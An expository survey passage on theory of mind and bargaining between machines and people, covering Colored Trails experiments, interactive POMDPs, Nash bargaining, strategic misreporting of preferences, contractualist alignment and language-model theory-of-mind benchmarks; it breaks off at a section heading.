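The first-order agent keeps track of how well its first-order predictions fit Ben's behaviour, and gives more weight to its zero-order record when the fit is poor.

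A second-order agent also considers that Ben may be trying to infer its goal from its offers, so it can choose an offer for what the offer reveals, even if it expects Ben to refuse. De Weerd and colleagues compare two possible offers in this game. One would let Ben rule out five of the agent's possible goals, and the other only two. *Savvy software agents can encourage the use of second-order theory of mind* (de Weerd, Broers and Verbrugge, 2015) explains that if the agent offered Ben the black chip, for instance, he could infer that the agent can do without it. Ben could then propose a trade that suits them both. The agent can also use its offers to mislead Ben about its goal, and it chooses between informing and misleading him based on which it expects to score better.

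### What happened when the agents traded with each other

De Weerd and colleagues ran each pairing of agents through ten series of 1,000 games, after 200 practice games, and varied both agents' learning speeds.

Pairs of zero-order agents did surprisingly well when both had a learning speed of about 0.2, gaining more than 400 points between them after an average of 4.4 turns. But each agent could do better by learning more slowly, because an agent that hardly changes its estimates keeps repeating an offer that favours it until a faster learner gives way. If both agents stop learning, they repeat their offers until the talks fail, and both lose points for the rounds they played. De Weerd and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but both lose if both do so. They infer from the scores at different learning speeds that natural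 selection would push zero-order agents towards this failure.

When a first-order agent responds to a zero-order agent's opening offer, both gain on average at every combination of learning speeds. This holds even if the zero-order agent never adapts, because the first-order agent works out what its stubborn partner needs and finds a trade the partner will accept. The stubborn partner gets most of the gain, but the first-order agent still does better than it would without a trade.

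This protection failed when the first-order agent had to make the opening offer and its own learning speed was 0.4 or lower. The agent assumed that its partner learned as slowly as it did, concluded that a deal wasn't worth what it would take to reach, and withdrew before offering anything. This projection prevented a deal, just as stubbornness did.

Two first-order agents gained the most in total when both adapted quickly, but the slower one usually got the larger share. Each therefore had a reason to slow to a speed of about 0.2, which reduced the total.

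A second-order agent did no better against a zero-order partner than a first-order agent did. Against a first-order partner, it usually got the larger share, regardless of which agent opened or how fast each learned. When two second-order agents met, they divided the gain fairly evenly. Each agent's share and the pair's total were largest at the same low but nonzero learning speed, so neither agent had a reason to reduce the total to get more for itself. These agents place no value on fairness or on the partner's score, and De Weerd and colleagues describe the result as "calculated selfishness".

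They had expected the total to rise with the theory of mind of either agent, but found no evidence that it does so directly. The best total for two second-order agents was lower than the best for two zero-order agents, partly because second-order agents open with offers they expect the partner to refuse, which makes the talks longer. However, second-order agents gain stability, because they have no reason to abandon the strategy that works best for the pair.

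The stable, even split appeared when both sides used second-order theory of mind. If a person bargains with a machine and only the machine reasons at that level, the simulations suggest that the machine will take the larger share.

### Trading with people

De Weerd and colleagues then had 27 students at the University of Groningen play 24 games each, in three blocks of eight. The students faced a zero-order, a first-order and a second-order agent, one per block, in varying order. They knew they were playing a computer called Alex and would meet different "clients", but nobody told them that the depth of its reasoning would change. Each game ended after at most six offers, and players had a minute for each decision. The three best scorers won 15, 10 and 5 euros.

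| The students' partner | Difference in score | Closeness to the efficient boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order agent | Students 60 points ahead | Between the other two |
| First-order agent | Students 50 points behind | Typically far |
| Second-order agent | No significant difference | Closest |

The students and the agent usually both gained from trading, and neither side systematically exploited the other. However, no outcome was Pareto-efficient. According to de Weerd and colleagues, every student could have scored more without lowering the agent's score, and the time limit may be part of the reason they didn't.

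The size of the gaps is hard to interpret because the two papers on this experiment describe the scoring differently. *Savvy software agents* reports 50 points for reaching the goal and 5 for a spare chip, a tenth of the values in the simulations, but *Negotiating with other minds* doesn't mention this change. The direction is clearer. First-order agents gave up most of the gain to zero-order partners in the simulations, but they came out ahead of the students in the experiment. The students' offers didn't resemble those of zero-order agents either.

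To estimate how deeply the students reasoned, the researchers used a third-order agent to infer which order of reasoning had produced their offers. The offers looked more like first- and second-order reasoning than zero-order reasoning, and significantly more like second-order reasoning when the student faced a second-order agent. The students seem to have adjusted to a more sophisticated partner within a few games, without being told to.

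This is encouraging, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers used the third-order agent to measure how closely a student's offers resembled those of an artificial agent, but a student could have made the same offers for another reason, such as copying the partner's bargaining style. They also picked games in which the different orders would lead to different outcomes, so depth would probably matter less in a random sample of games.

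Agents and students both averaged about 15 points more when the agent made the first offer, except that students facing a second-order agent did better when they made the first offer themselves. Zero- and first-order agents open with offers they expect the partner to accept, and these tend to be generous. A second-order agent opens with an offer meant to change the partner's beliefs, which is usually less generous. A person who takes that offer as the agent's real position could therefore settle for too little.

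### Recognising a tough bargainer

An agent can also model how someone bargains without working out their particular goal. Stevens, Daamen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Cognitive Agents to Train Negotiation Skills*, studied this with the Game of Nines, in which two players divide nine points. Each player has a secret minimum, which works as a reservation value, the worst deal a negotiator would still accept. A player's profit is their share minus this minimum. If the players agree, every extra point for one is a point less for the other.

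In the first experiment, 21 people played against two simple programs. One aimed for an even split but demanded more if the player exaggerated their minimum. The other gave a false minimum and demanded a lot, but would usually accept a final offer that left it at least one point of profit. The best approach was to be honest with the first and tough with the second. Only the best-scoring quarter of players seemed to adapt to their opponent, while the middle half seemed to play aggressively against both.

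Stevens and colleagues then built an agent that adapts to its opponent. It stores 30 examples of moves, which they labelled cooperative, aggressive or neutral. After each move by the opponent, it takes the opponent's perspective and retrieves the example that fits best. As evidence accumulates, it classifies the opponent as cooperative or aggressive and plays the same way. In simulations it scored well against both programs, though early mistakes sometimes made it escalate needlessly against the fair one.

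In pilot tests, a few people exploited this agent by getting it to cooperate when it should have been tough. Stevens and colleagues then let it walk away from poor deals. A negotiator that relies on a partner model therefore also needs a limit on what it will accept, in case the model is wrong or the partner has manipulated it.

### Interactive POMDPs

The agents in Colored Trails are designed specifically for one kind of bargaining. The general formalism for planning that takes other minds into account is the interactive POMDP, which *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) defines for agents whose objectives may conflict.

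An ordinary POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes an agent that has to act without knowing the exact state of the world. In a standard example, there is a tiger behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The prize is worth 10 and meeting the tiger −100. The agent can also pay 1 to listen for a growl, but it hears wrongly 15% of the time. If it has only one move left, opening a door is better than listening only if it is more than 90% sure that the prize is there, because

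0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1

Now suppose a second player can open the doors too. An ordinary POMDP treats this player as noise, a fixed chance that the situation will change by itself. The agent can't learn what the other player knows or is trying to do. An interactive POMDP puts the other player into the state that the agent reasons about:

IS = S × M

S is the set of possible states of the physical world, and M is the set of possible models of the other player. The agent has a probability for every combination of the two and updates these probabilities as it observes the game. The full definition is

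⟨IS, A, T, Ω, O, R⟩

where A contains the players' joint actions and T gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Ω is the set of things the agent can observe, O gives their probabilities, and R is the agent's own reward.

Some of the models in M are "subintentional", meaning they describe behaviour without referring to beliefs or wants. In one of these, the other player chooses every action equally often. "Intentional" models give the other player beliefs, preferences and a rational way of choosing. Those beliefs can include models of the agent, which contain beliefs about the other player, and so on. In the terms used for Colored Trails, a zero-order agent has only subintentional models, and each further order adds a layer of intentional ones.

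Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that an agent planning in this way does at least as well as one that treats the other player as noise, and usually better. If the nesting has no limit, a computer can approach the best plan but never finish calculating it, so in practice designers limit its depth. Even then, finding a plan takes a lot of computation. Nested beliefs worsen two problems that *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) points out: the agent must track every combination of physical state and possible belief, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks.

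Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, propose a cheaper version. Their agent assumes that players' reasoning levels follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts:

P(level k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Here λ is the average level. A level-0 player acts at random or follows a simple rule, and a player at any higher level plays the best response to the levels below. With an average of 1.5, about 22% of players would be at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 19% at higher levels.

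The agent then revises the average as it watches its partner. Its starting estimate is a/b, where a larger b means that it is more confident. After m rounds, the new estimate is

λ = (a + sum of the levels observed) / (b + m)

If an agent starts with a = 3 and b = 2 and sees its partner play at levels 2, 2, 1 and 2, its estimate rises from 1.5 to 10/6, or about 1.67. The method is easy to compute, but Zhu and colleagues left experiments for later work. It also requires the partner's level in each round, but two levels will often lead to the same move.

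### How deeply a machine should reason

One argument for limiting how deeply agents reason about others is that people don't reason very deeply in most strategic games. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) cite an estimate by Camerer and colleagues that people average 1.5 steps of reasoning in games they play once. Another estimate is 0.5. An agent needs to reason only one order deeper than its partner to respond well, so a fourth-order agent that takes its partner to be first-order will behave like a second-order agent. Second-order reasoning should therefore be enough against most people, though results from the Groningen students suggest that people may reason more deeply when their partner does.

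The 2022 paper also tests how much the setting matters. In this version of Colored Trails, two rivals each make a single offer to a third player, who accepts the better one or neither. Everyone can see everyone's goal. De Weerd and colleagues compared games on a board that never changed with games in which the board, chips and goals were new every time. The table shows the average gain of a player whose rival was zero-order:

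| Setting | Zero-order player | First-order player |
|---|---|---|
| The same game every time | 14.8 | 16.8 |
| A new game every time | 0 | 22.0 |

Players that rely on a record of past offers do nearly as well in a familiar setting as players that reason about minds. The record is useless in a new setting, but a player with first-order theory of mind can still work out what the others want. Second- and third-order reasoning improved results further when the rival also had theory of mind, but fourth-order reasoning added no further improvement.

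The contrast is partly due to how the zero-order player learned. It kept a separate record for every combination of board, chips and goal, so on a new board it had no relevant experience and asked for all the chips. The zero-order agents of 2015, which grouped offers by the number of chips, coped with new boards quite well. A better way of grouping experience can therefore provide some of the benefit attributed to theory of mind in this experiment.

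Much of the benefit went to the third player. When both rivals were zero-order and the game never changed, each rival gained 15.0 points on average and the third player gained 21.4. When both were second-order, each rival gained 14.4 and the third player gained 28.1, because each rival expected the other to make a good offer and tried to beat it. Second-order reasoning made a rival more generous only if it thought the other rival was capable of first-order reasoning. A customer has more to gain from a seller's partner model if another seller has one too.

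More depth can also hurt when two partners' orders don't fit together. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, using agents built on the language model Llama 3.3. In their simplest game, two agents simultaneously choose A or B in each of 15 rounds, and both earn 5 points whenever their choices differ. They start with the same choice and remember only the partner's last choice. Pairs whose orders differed by exactly one earned the full 75 points, and all other pairs earned 0.

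Two zero-order agents fail because both switch, so their choices match again. Two first-order agents fail because each expects the other to switch, so both stay where they are. But when a first-order agent plays with a zero-order one, it correctly expects its partner to switch and stays put, so their choices differ.

Mu and colleagues therefore built an agent that estimates its partner's order from past moves and adjusts its own. In this game it earned at least 70 points on average with every partner of fixed order. Two adaptive agents had more trouble coordinating with each other. When both always relied on whichever order had predicted best so far, they earned nothing. When they chose among the orders at random, favouring those that had predicted well, they earned about 68.

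Both agents always receive the same reward in these games, so the results don't carry over directly to bargaining, where interests conflict. Depth of reasoning also mattered less when the agents had more ways to succeed (three options instead of two) and chose more randomly. Under those conditions, pairs that should have failed earned between 40 and 66 points, and one pair that should have succeeded earned only 46.5. The second-order agents in Colored Trails did well with partners of equal depth, probably because they could fall back to a lower order when their predictions failed. A machine that deals with people needs the same flexibility, because it can't know in advance how deeply a particular person will reason.

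### When to think about the other mind at all

Some tasks don't require a machine to model anyone's mind. ASIST, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, set out to build AI coaches with something like theory of mind to support search and rescue teams. According to Gurney, the coaches made useful contributions, but their ability to model minds was largely redundant because the teams could do the experimental tasks well without much social interaction. Researchers should check that a task requires theory of mind before using it as a test. Otherwise, the results won't show whether the ability works or is useful.

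Gurney's causal model, published in June 2026, is an attempt to say when an agent in a conflict should reason about the other side's mind. It starts from four facts about the situation and the agent: how complex the conflict is, how much the two sides' information differs, whether the conflict has an analytical solution, and how sophisticated the agent is. From these, the agent forms its own view of the situation, which may be mistaken. It should start to reason about the other mind if

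a × IA + b × (1 − AT) + c × |RS − 1| > threshold

IA is the difference in information, from 0 to 1. AT, also from 0 to 1, is the agent's ability to find the best move by analysis alone. RS is the agent's own sophistication divided by the sophistication it attributes to the other side. The agent bases its first estimate of the other side on its own ability, then corrects it as it sees how they behave.

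Gurney leaves the weights a, b and c open, but setting them and the threshold to 1 shows how the rule works. The letting agency's software has little information about what the tenant can afford (IA = 0.8), can't calculate the best offer (AT = 0.3) and rates itself as slightly more sophisticated than the tenant (RS = 1.2). The sum is 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.7, which is above the threshold, so the software should model the tenant's mind. A cleaning robot that can read the airport's arrivals board might have IA = 0.1, AT = 0.9 and RS = 1. Its sum is 0.2, so it should just follow the timetable.

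The agent then decides whether to trust the result. It is more likely to if it is sophisticated and the other side's behaviour gives clear signals, and less likely if the conflict is complex. If it rejects the result, it relies on analysis or rules of thumb instead.

The equation doesn't quite match Gurney's view that a difference in information (IA) is necessary. Because the equation adds its three terms, an agent could pass the threshold with IA = 0 if it found the problem hard enough. Gurney acknowledges this and suggests that multiplying by IA might be more accurate, but keeps the sum for now because it is more flexible.

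The last term, the ratio RS, can't distinguish a real advantage from an imagined one. Gurney interprets any value other than 1 as a sign that the agent has misjudged the other side, but a second-order agent that correctly recognises a first-order partner would also have a value above 1.

Part of the motivation is also weakly supported. Gurney cites the 2022 Colored Trails study as evidence that higher-order reasoning is detrimental in simple settings, but the study still found gains there, though smaller ones. Deeper reasoning could still be a net loss once a designer accounts for the computation it uses, which the study didn't do.

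Gurney counts the agent as successful if it forms an accurate picture of the other side, regardless of how it uses that picture. The model has not yet been validated, and Gurney plans to start with simulations. These should show whether an agent that reasons about other minds only when the rule requires it can be as accurate as one that always does, with fewer cycles of reasoning. Gurney would also have to use them to estimate the weights, which are still unknown.

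## Choosing a compromise once both sides' interests are known

A machine with an accurate model of its partner must still choose a compromise. Suppose each of the two vehicles at the bottleneck has an accurate model of the other's utility for every outcome. Each still gets more utility from going first, and both orders of passing are Pareto-efficient. The vehicles need a rule for choosing between the two orders, and sensible rules can select different ones.

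### The empathic agent

Kampik and colleagues define a conflict of interest and, in the same chapter, propose a rule for resolving one. Their "empathic agent" pursues its own best outcome if everyone finds it acceptable. Otherwise, it looks for the outcome that is best for all parties together.

The agent first tests which options are acceptable. At the bottleneck, only two remain, and they differ in who passes first. A designer has to write this test for each setting.

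The agent then multiplies the parties' utilities and looks for the highest product:

- If A drives and B waits, the product is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8.
- If A waits and B drives, it is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

So A waits. The acceptability test is essential because two negative numbers have a positive product. Without the test, a crash worth −10 to each vehicle would score 100, higher than either safe outcome.

The agent comes in three versions. The naive one checks only whether its own favourite outcome is acceptable, which is why two naive vehicles crash. The lazy one also considers what will happen if the other agent pursues its own favourite. If the result would be worse for the lazy agent than the outcome with the highest product, it chooses that outcome instead. It is lazy because it ignores every outcome between these two. The full version picks the Nash equilibrium with the highest product. A Nash equilibrium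 is an outcome where neither side could do better by changing only its own action.

Lazy and full agents both make A wait at the bottleneck, but they can differ elsewhere. In another of the chapter's examples, A and B are choosing a concert:

| Concert they attend together | A's utility | B's utility | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 6 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| Stravinsky | 5 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
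| Mozart | 3 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

Each agent gets 1 from going alone, except that A gets 4 from hearing Stravinsky alone. Naive agents go separately, A to Bach and B to Mozart, and get 1 each. Lazy agents choose Mozart, but A would then do better by going to Stravinsky alone. Full agents choose Stravinsky, because neither gains by leaving.

Kampik and colleagues add that A is banned from the Stravinsky venue. A then has no reason to leave Mozart, so full agents should choose it too. (The chapter reports Bach, but its formula bans B instead of A.)

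Maximising the sum of their utilities would send them to Bach, where B gains only 0.1 over going alone. Kampik and colleagues chose to maximise the product instead, to bring in "some notion of fairness", and say that utilities can be combined in other ways.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The product rule closely resembles a much older one. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should agree on if they bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. The answer is the agreement that maximises

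(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

where u is a party's utility from the agreement and d is its utility if they fail to agree, called the disagreement point. Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets a few conditions. No other agreement may be better for both, and parties in identical positions must get the same. Removing options they would not have chosen must not change the result, and neither must the units in which each side's utility is measured.

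In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings. Under this rule, the best trade gains 12 for Bill and 5 for Jack, for a product of 60. As part of it, Bill gives Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. The sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56, so the more even division is better under the rule despite its lower total.

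### Comparing one party's utility with another's

Adding the utilities in that example makes sense only if a point for Bill is worth as much as a point for Jack, but Nash treats their scales as arbitrary. Vehicle A's utilities would describe the same preferences if they were all multiplied by 10. Yet the sums would become 10.8 if A drives and 10 if A waits, so a machine that maximises the sum would now let A go first. A machine that maximises the product would still make A wait, because the change multiplies both products by 10, giving 8 if A drives and 9 if A waits.

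The product depends on where each scale starts. If we add 9 to all of B's utilities, the raw products become 1 × 9.8 = 9.8 and 0.9 × 10 = 9, so A drives. Subtracting B's utility at the disagreement point, which has also risen by 9, restores the original answer. Kampik and colleagues multiply the raw utilities, which matches Nash's rule at the bottleneck because waiting forever, the natural disagreement point, happens to be worth 0 to both.

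A shared value system makes the agents' utilities comparable. Each agent first works out a joint action's consequences for itself, such as "wait 10 units of time". A function shared by all agents then turns these consequences into utilities, so the same wait has the same utility for everyone. This comparability is stipulated, and someone has to decide which consequences the function counts. If it counts only waiting time, it treats a commuter and a patient on the way to hospital alike.

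In a companion paper, *Implementing Argumentation-enabled Empathic Agents*, Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren (2018) describe one agent that picks advertisements and another that protects the user. A vodka advertisement is worth 3 to the advertiser's agent and −100 to the user, while a university advertisement is worth 1 to the agent and 10 to the user. They simply assume that these numbers are comparable. The agents can also argue about what is acceptable. If the advertiser's agent considers the vodka advertisement acceptable, the user's agent can object that the user is an alcoholic, and the advertiser's agent then withdraws the advertisement.

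The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* quotes a textbook's claim that Nash's rule involves no comparison of utilities between people, and asks whether this is true. The calculation doesn't require one, so the rule would still make A wait even if everything at the bottleneck mattered ten times as much to A as to B.

Using the disagreement point as the baseline also favours whoever would do better without a deal. Suppose a landlord and a tenant can share a gain of 10, but without a deal the landlord gets 4 and the tenant gets nothing. The Nash rule gives the landlord 7 and the tenant 3. That may be a good prediction of how they would bargain, but it is hardly a standard of fairness independent of their bargaining power.

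Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, compares several rules on one example, in which the European Union and a country that wants to join negotiate a tariff *t* between 0 and 1. The country prefers a high tariff and the EU a low one, and both get 0 if talks fail. The last row of this table adds the result of maximising the sum:

| Rule | EU: 1 − t, country: t | EU: 1 − t, country: √t | EU: 2(1 − t), country: t |
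|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Equal gains | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Largest sum | Any tariff | 0.25 | 0 |

The last column differs from the first only in that the EU's scale is doubled, and only the Nash rule gives the same tariff in both. In the middle column, the country is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a guaranteed middling tariff to a gamble with the same average. The Nash rule gives it a worse deal because of this.

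### When a party misreports what it wants

Suppose vehicle A has a human driver, and vehicle B is a machine that has to rely on what the driver reports. The driver claims that waiting is worth 0.7 when it is actually worth 0.9. The products become 0.8 if A drives and 0.7 if A waits, so the machine gives way. The driver gains 0.1 and the machine's side loses 0.2. Any claim below 0.8 would have had the same result, whether the machine compared products or sums.

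The Nash rule's insensitivity to scale doesn't prevent this, because the driver has changed the ratio between the values of two outcomes, not just their units. In the tariff example, the risk-averse country can raise its tariff from 0.33 to 0.5 by pretending to be risk-neutral. Kıbrıs shows that each side does best by pretending this, whatever the other does.

A shared value system helps a little because the driver has to claim a consequence, such as being late for surgery, rather than just announce a utility. The machine may be able to check that claim. A good partner model could also lead the machine to discount an unlikely claim, though a driver who knows this could make the claim more believable.

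### What the impossibility results imply

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that choose among three or more outcomes without using chance and must work for any preferences. Every such rule either lets one party dictate the outcome or sometimes gives someone a reason to misreport their preferences. So replacing the product with another such rule can't make honesty the best policy in every situation unless one party dictates the outcome. The theorem doesn't imply that people usually lie, or that they can gain by lying in most situations.

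It also does not settle the bottleneck case, because two outcomes, and only two, pass the acceptability test. The vehicles could toss a coin, and neither would gain by lying. But tossing a coin doesn't account for B losing more by waiting, so the expected total falls from 1.9 to 1.85.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar trade-off for AI systems whose decisions affect many people. Under two of its methods, people can't gain by exaggerating, but a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. One method holds a vote on each decision and counts only which option each person prefers, ignoring how strongly they say they care. The other picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences.

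Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, study a buyer and a seller who each keep secret what an object is worth to them. They show that in general no trading procedure can ensure every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy if both sides must take part willingly and have no reason to misreport. A landlord who would accept 900 euros and a tenant who would pay 1,000 may therefore fail to agree, because each has a reason to hold out for a better price.

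*How Pervasive Is the Myerson-Satterthwaite Impossibility?* (Othman and Sandholm) reports that this result always holds when the two sides' possible valuations are continuous, have no gaps and overlap, but can fail when there are only a few possible valuations. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) notes that the result also doesn't hold for a single object if someone else fixes the price and the procedure only has to complete the sales that both sides want at that price. If the rent is fixed at 950 euros, for example, the landlord and the tenant can honestly say yes. But a landlord who needs 960 would turn down a tenant willing to pay 1,000.

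The theorem doesn't apply directly to the bottleneck, because nobody there is selling anything. It would become relevant if A owned the right of way and B could buy it. The theorem also assumes that each side's limit is secret, which is less true when an agent has a good model of its partner. Rental software that inferred the most a tenant would pay could close every worthwhile deal, though on the landlord's terms.

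### Making it costly to mislead

In an assistance game with one person, that person has no reason to mislead the machine, because both receive the same reward. This changes when the machine serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that maximises the sum of several people's rewards while each person cares only about their own. In the paper's small simulated world, a person could sometimes do better by giving a misleading demonstration than by acting on their real preferences.

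Developers face a version of this problem when they train a language model on many people's judgements. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey, describes how people who rate a model's answers can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) presents a training method that limits how much anyone can gain this way, though it doesn't remove the incentive.

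Fickinger and colleagues suggest learning people's preferences from choices that matter to the people who make them. Suppose Ana and two coworkers share a robot that fetches one dish for the group. Soup is worth 0.5 to Ana, curry 0.4 and salad 0.1. One coworker votes for curry and the other for salad. If Ana votes for soup, the robot picks at random from a three-way tie, which is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she pretends to prefer curry, curry wins and she gets 0.4.

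Now suppose the robot learns by watching what each of them eats the day before. If Ana eats soup, she gets 0.5 that day and 0.33 on average the next, or 0.83 in total. If she eats curry to mislead the robot, she gets 0.4 on both days, or 0.8 in total, so she does better by being honest.

In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) calculate how much this helps with three voters and three options. When voters care only about the robot's choice, a third of all possible preferences give a voter a reason to lie in some situation. The share falls to a ninth when voters care as much about the demonstration as about the robot's choice.

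They also prove that honesty is always best if the demonstration matters enough. Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10. A person who chooses a dish to mislead the robot loses at least 1 point and gains at most 10 from the robot's later choice. Lying therefore can't benefit them if the demonstration counts more than ten times as much as that later choice. This condition can be demanding. In one of their simulations, the strategic person had a reason to be honest only once the demonstration counted about 100 times as much as the later choice.

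People can mislead a machine online with few consequences for themselves. In 2016, pranksters took less than a day to teach Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences. That is plausible for pranks, but people might also hide sincere, unpopular views when using a work account.

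Even when people demonstrate their preferences honestly, a robot can miss the best compromise. If Ana values soup at 0.6 and curry at 0.4, and Ben values salad at 0.6 and curry at 0.4, curry has the highest total. But neither will choose it first, so the robot never learns that both quite like it. Fickinger and colleagues propose a procedure that rewards each person for a given choice only once, which leads people to reveal their second and third preferences. Its guarantee weakens as the number of options grows, and they have not tested any of this with real people.

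### Agreed norms instead of combined preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that machines serving many people should not aim to maximise their combined preferences. The standard argument for maximising them relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If every person and the machine meet the usual conditions for rational choice, and the machine follows any preference that everyone shares, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. But choosing the weights requires comparing people's utilities, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that everyone has a complete utility function. They add that no developer has an incentive to build a machine that serves all of humanity impartially.

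Their alternative is contractualist, meaning it rests on principles people could agree to despite wanting different things. Machines would follow norms that the affected people negotiate for each role. Self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, for example, and an assistant would help its user without harming others. The assistant would still need a partner model to find out what its user wants, but the norms would limit what it does with that knowledge.

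At the bottleneck, the norm might be that the faster vehicle goes first. The machine would then only need to estimate each vehicle's speed, and the driver's claim that waiting is worth 0.7 would make no difference. People could still misrepresent their interests when they negotiate the norm, but a driver who expects to be in the faster vehicle on some days and the slower one on others has less reason to push for a one-sided rule.

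One objection is that people may never agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a machine can follow norms people *would* agree to, and that disagreement matters little when each party can use its own machine without affecting others. They also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. The first reply is the weakest, because someone has to predict what people would accept, and a machine making that prediction could project its designers' views onto them. Conflicts of interest between people and machines also often affect others, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider disagreement most dangerous in those cases.

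Another objection is that people's preferences may still be combined, only at the stage when people choose the norms. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes approximations that take less effort than full negotiation, but still assumes that the goal is mutual benefit, defined by people's preferences or welfare and "perhaps aggregated". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer a stricter test, under which norms must be justified to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This test avoids adding up utilities, but people can also disagree about what is reasonable.

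Knowing both sides' interests doesn't remove differences in bargaining power. A delivery company and a city could agree on a norm for kerb ramps without consulting wheelchair users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that fair norms need political institutions that represent everyone affected, and a machine can't create those institutions by modelling people better.

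## What language models learn about the other side, and how they use it

Every rule for choosing a compromise depends on both sides' interests. A machine that negotiates in ordinary language, now often a language model, has to infer the other side's interests from what they write and offer. Understanding the other side and using that understanding involve separate abilities, and a model can have one without the others. A model that handles rentals for the letting agency may be able to answer questions about what Sally believes in a story. It may also notice from a tenant's messages that she cares more about moving in before September than about the rent. And it may use this to reach a good deal, by offering an early move-in date in return for a longer lease.

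### From stories to action

Researchers first tested language models for theory of mind by asking them questions about stories. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Kosinski reported in 2023 that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic tests, although nobody had trained them to do so. Ullman responded the same year by making small changes that remove the false belief from the story. If Anne moves Sally's marble into a glass box, for example, Sally will see it when she comes back and will look there. Models often got these altered stories wrong. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work that traced many errors to a poor grasp of how the world works. A model that overlooks that glass is transparent will wrongly predict where Sally looks, even if it tracks beliefs perfectly.

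Other results were more favourable. Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 matched people on tests of false belief and outperformed them on irony. Street and colleagues reported adult-level performance on more deeply nested beliefs (cited in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, 2026). But the scores depended heavily on the test. A table in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) lists results for GPT-4 that range from the level of a six-year-old to that of an adult.

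Riemer and colleagues (2025) object that most of these tests measure "literal" theory of mind, the ability to state what someone believes, rather than "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's actions to a partner's beliefs.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to test what language models learn about each other and how well they use it. A few agents, each running on a language model, share a simulated house. Each agent has private information, can enter only some of the rooms and can send only a few messages. One might know which cabinet a bowl belongs on, while only another can reach that cabinet. The agents succeed if every object ends up where it should. Afterwards the researchers ask each agent what another one knows, such as whether it thinks the fridge is open. In half of the collection's tasks, agents also have private goals that compete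 with the shared one for time and messages.

Before accepting a task, the researchers let agents try it with all the private information revealed to everyone, and rejected it if they failed. The remaining failures should therefore come from trouble with who knows what, and not from trouble with finding rooms or picking things up. The table shows the average success rate per attempt, in per cent:

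| Model | Standard tasks: acting | Standard tasks: answering | Hard tasks: acting | Hard tasks: answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

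(Some attempts by the last three models never ran, and count as failures.)

The paper's headline figures are 0% for acting on the hard tasks and 45% for answering. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 0% counts only tasks that a model completed in all three attempts, while the 45% is an average over single attempts. When both are averaged over single attempts, the gap remains large on the hard tasks but mostly disappears on the standard tasks, where the two Gemini models were better at acting than at answering.

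The way the researchers made the hard tasks probably explains part of this. They generated new tasks from existing examples, and for the hard set 90% of those examples were tasks that current models had failed to complete. This lowers the scores for acting. The questions also seem to have become easier, since every model answered more of them correctly. So a model can know what its partner knows and still act badly, but these results don't show that models usually know more than they use.

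Juneja and colleagues also examined 40 failures and found that 37 came from poor coordination over who knew what. In one, the agent that knew the right cabinet told its partners only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. In another, an agent opened the fridge but never told the teammates who needed to know. Agents with private goals sometimes announced their goals so early that their partners could block them.

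### Deals with known preferences

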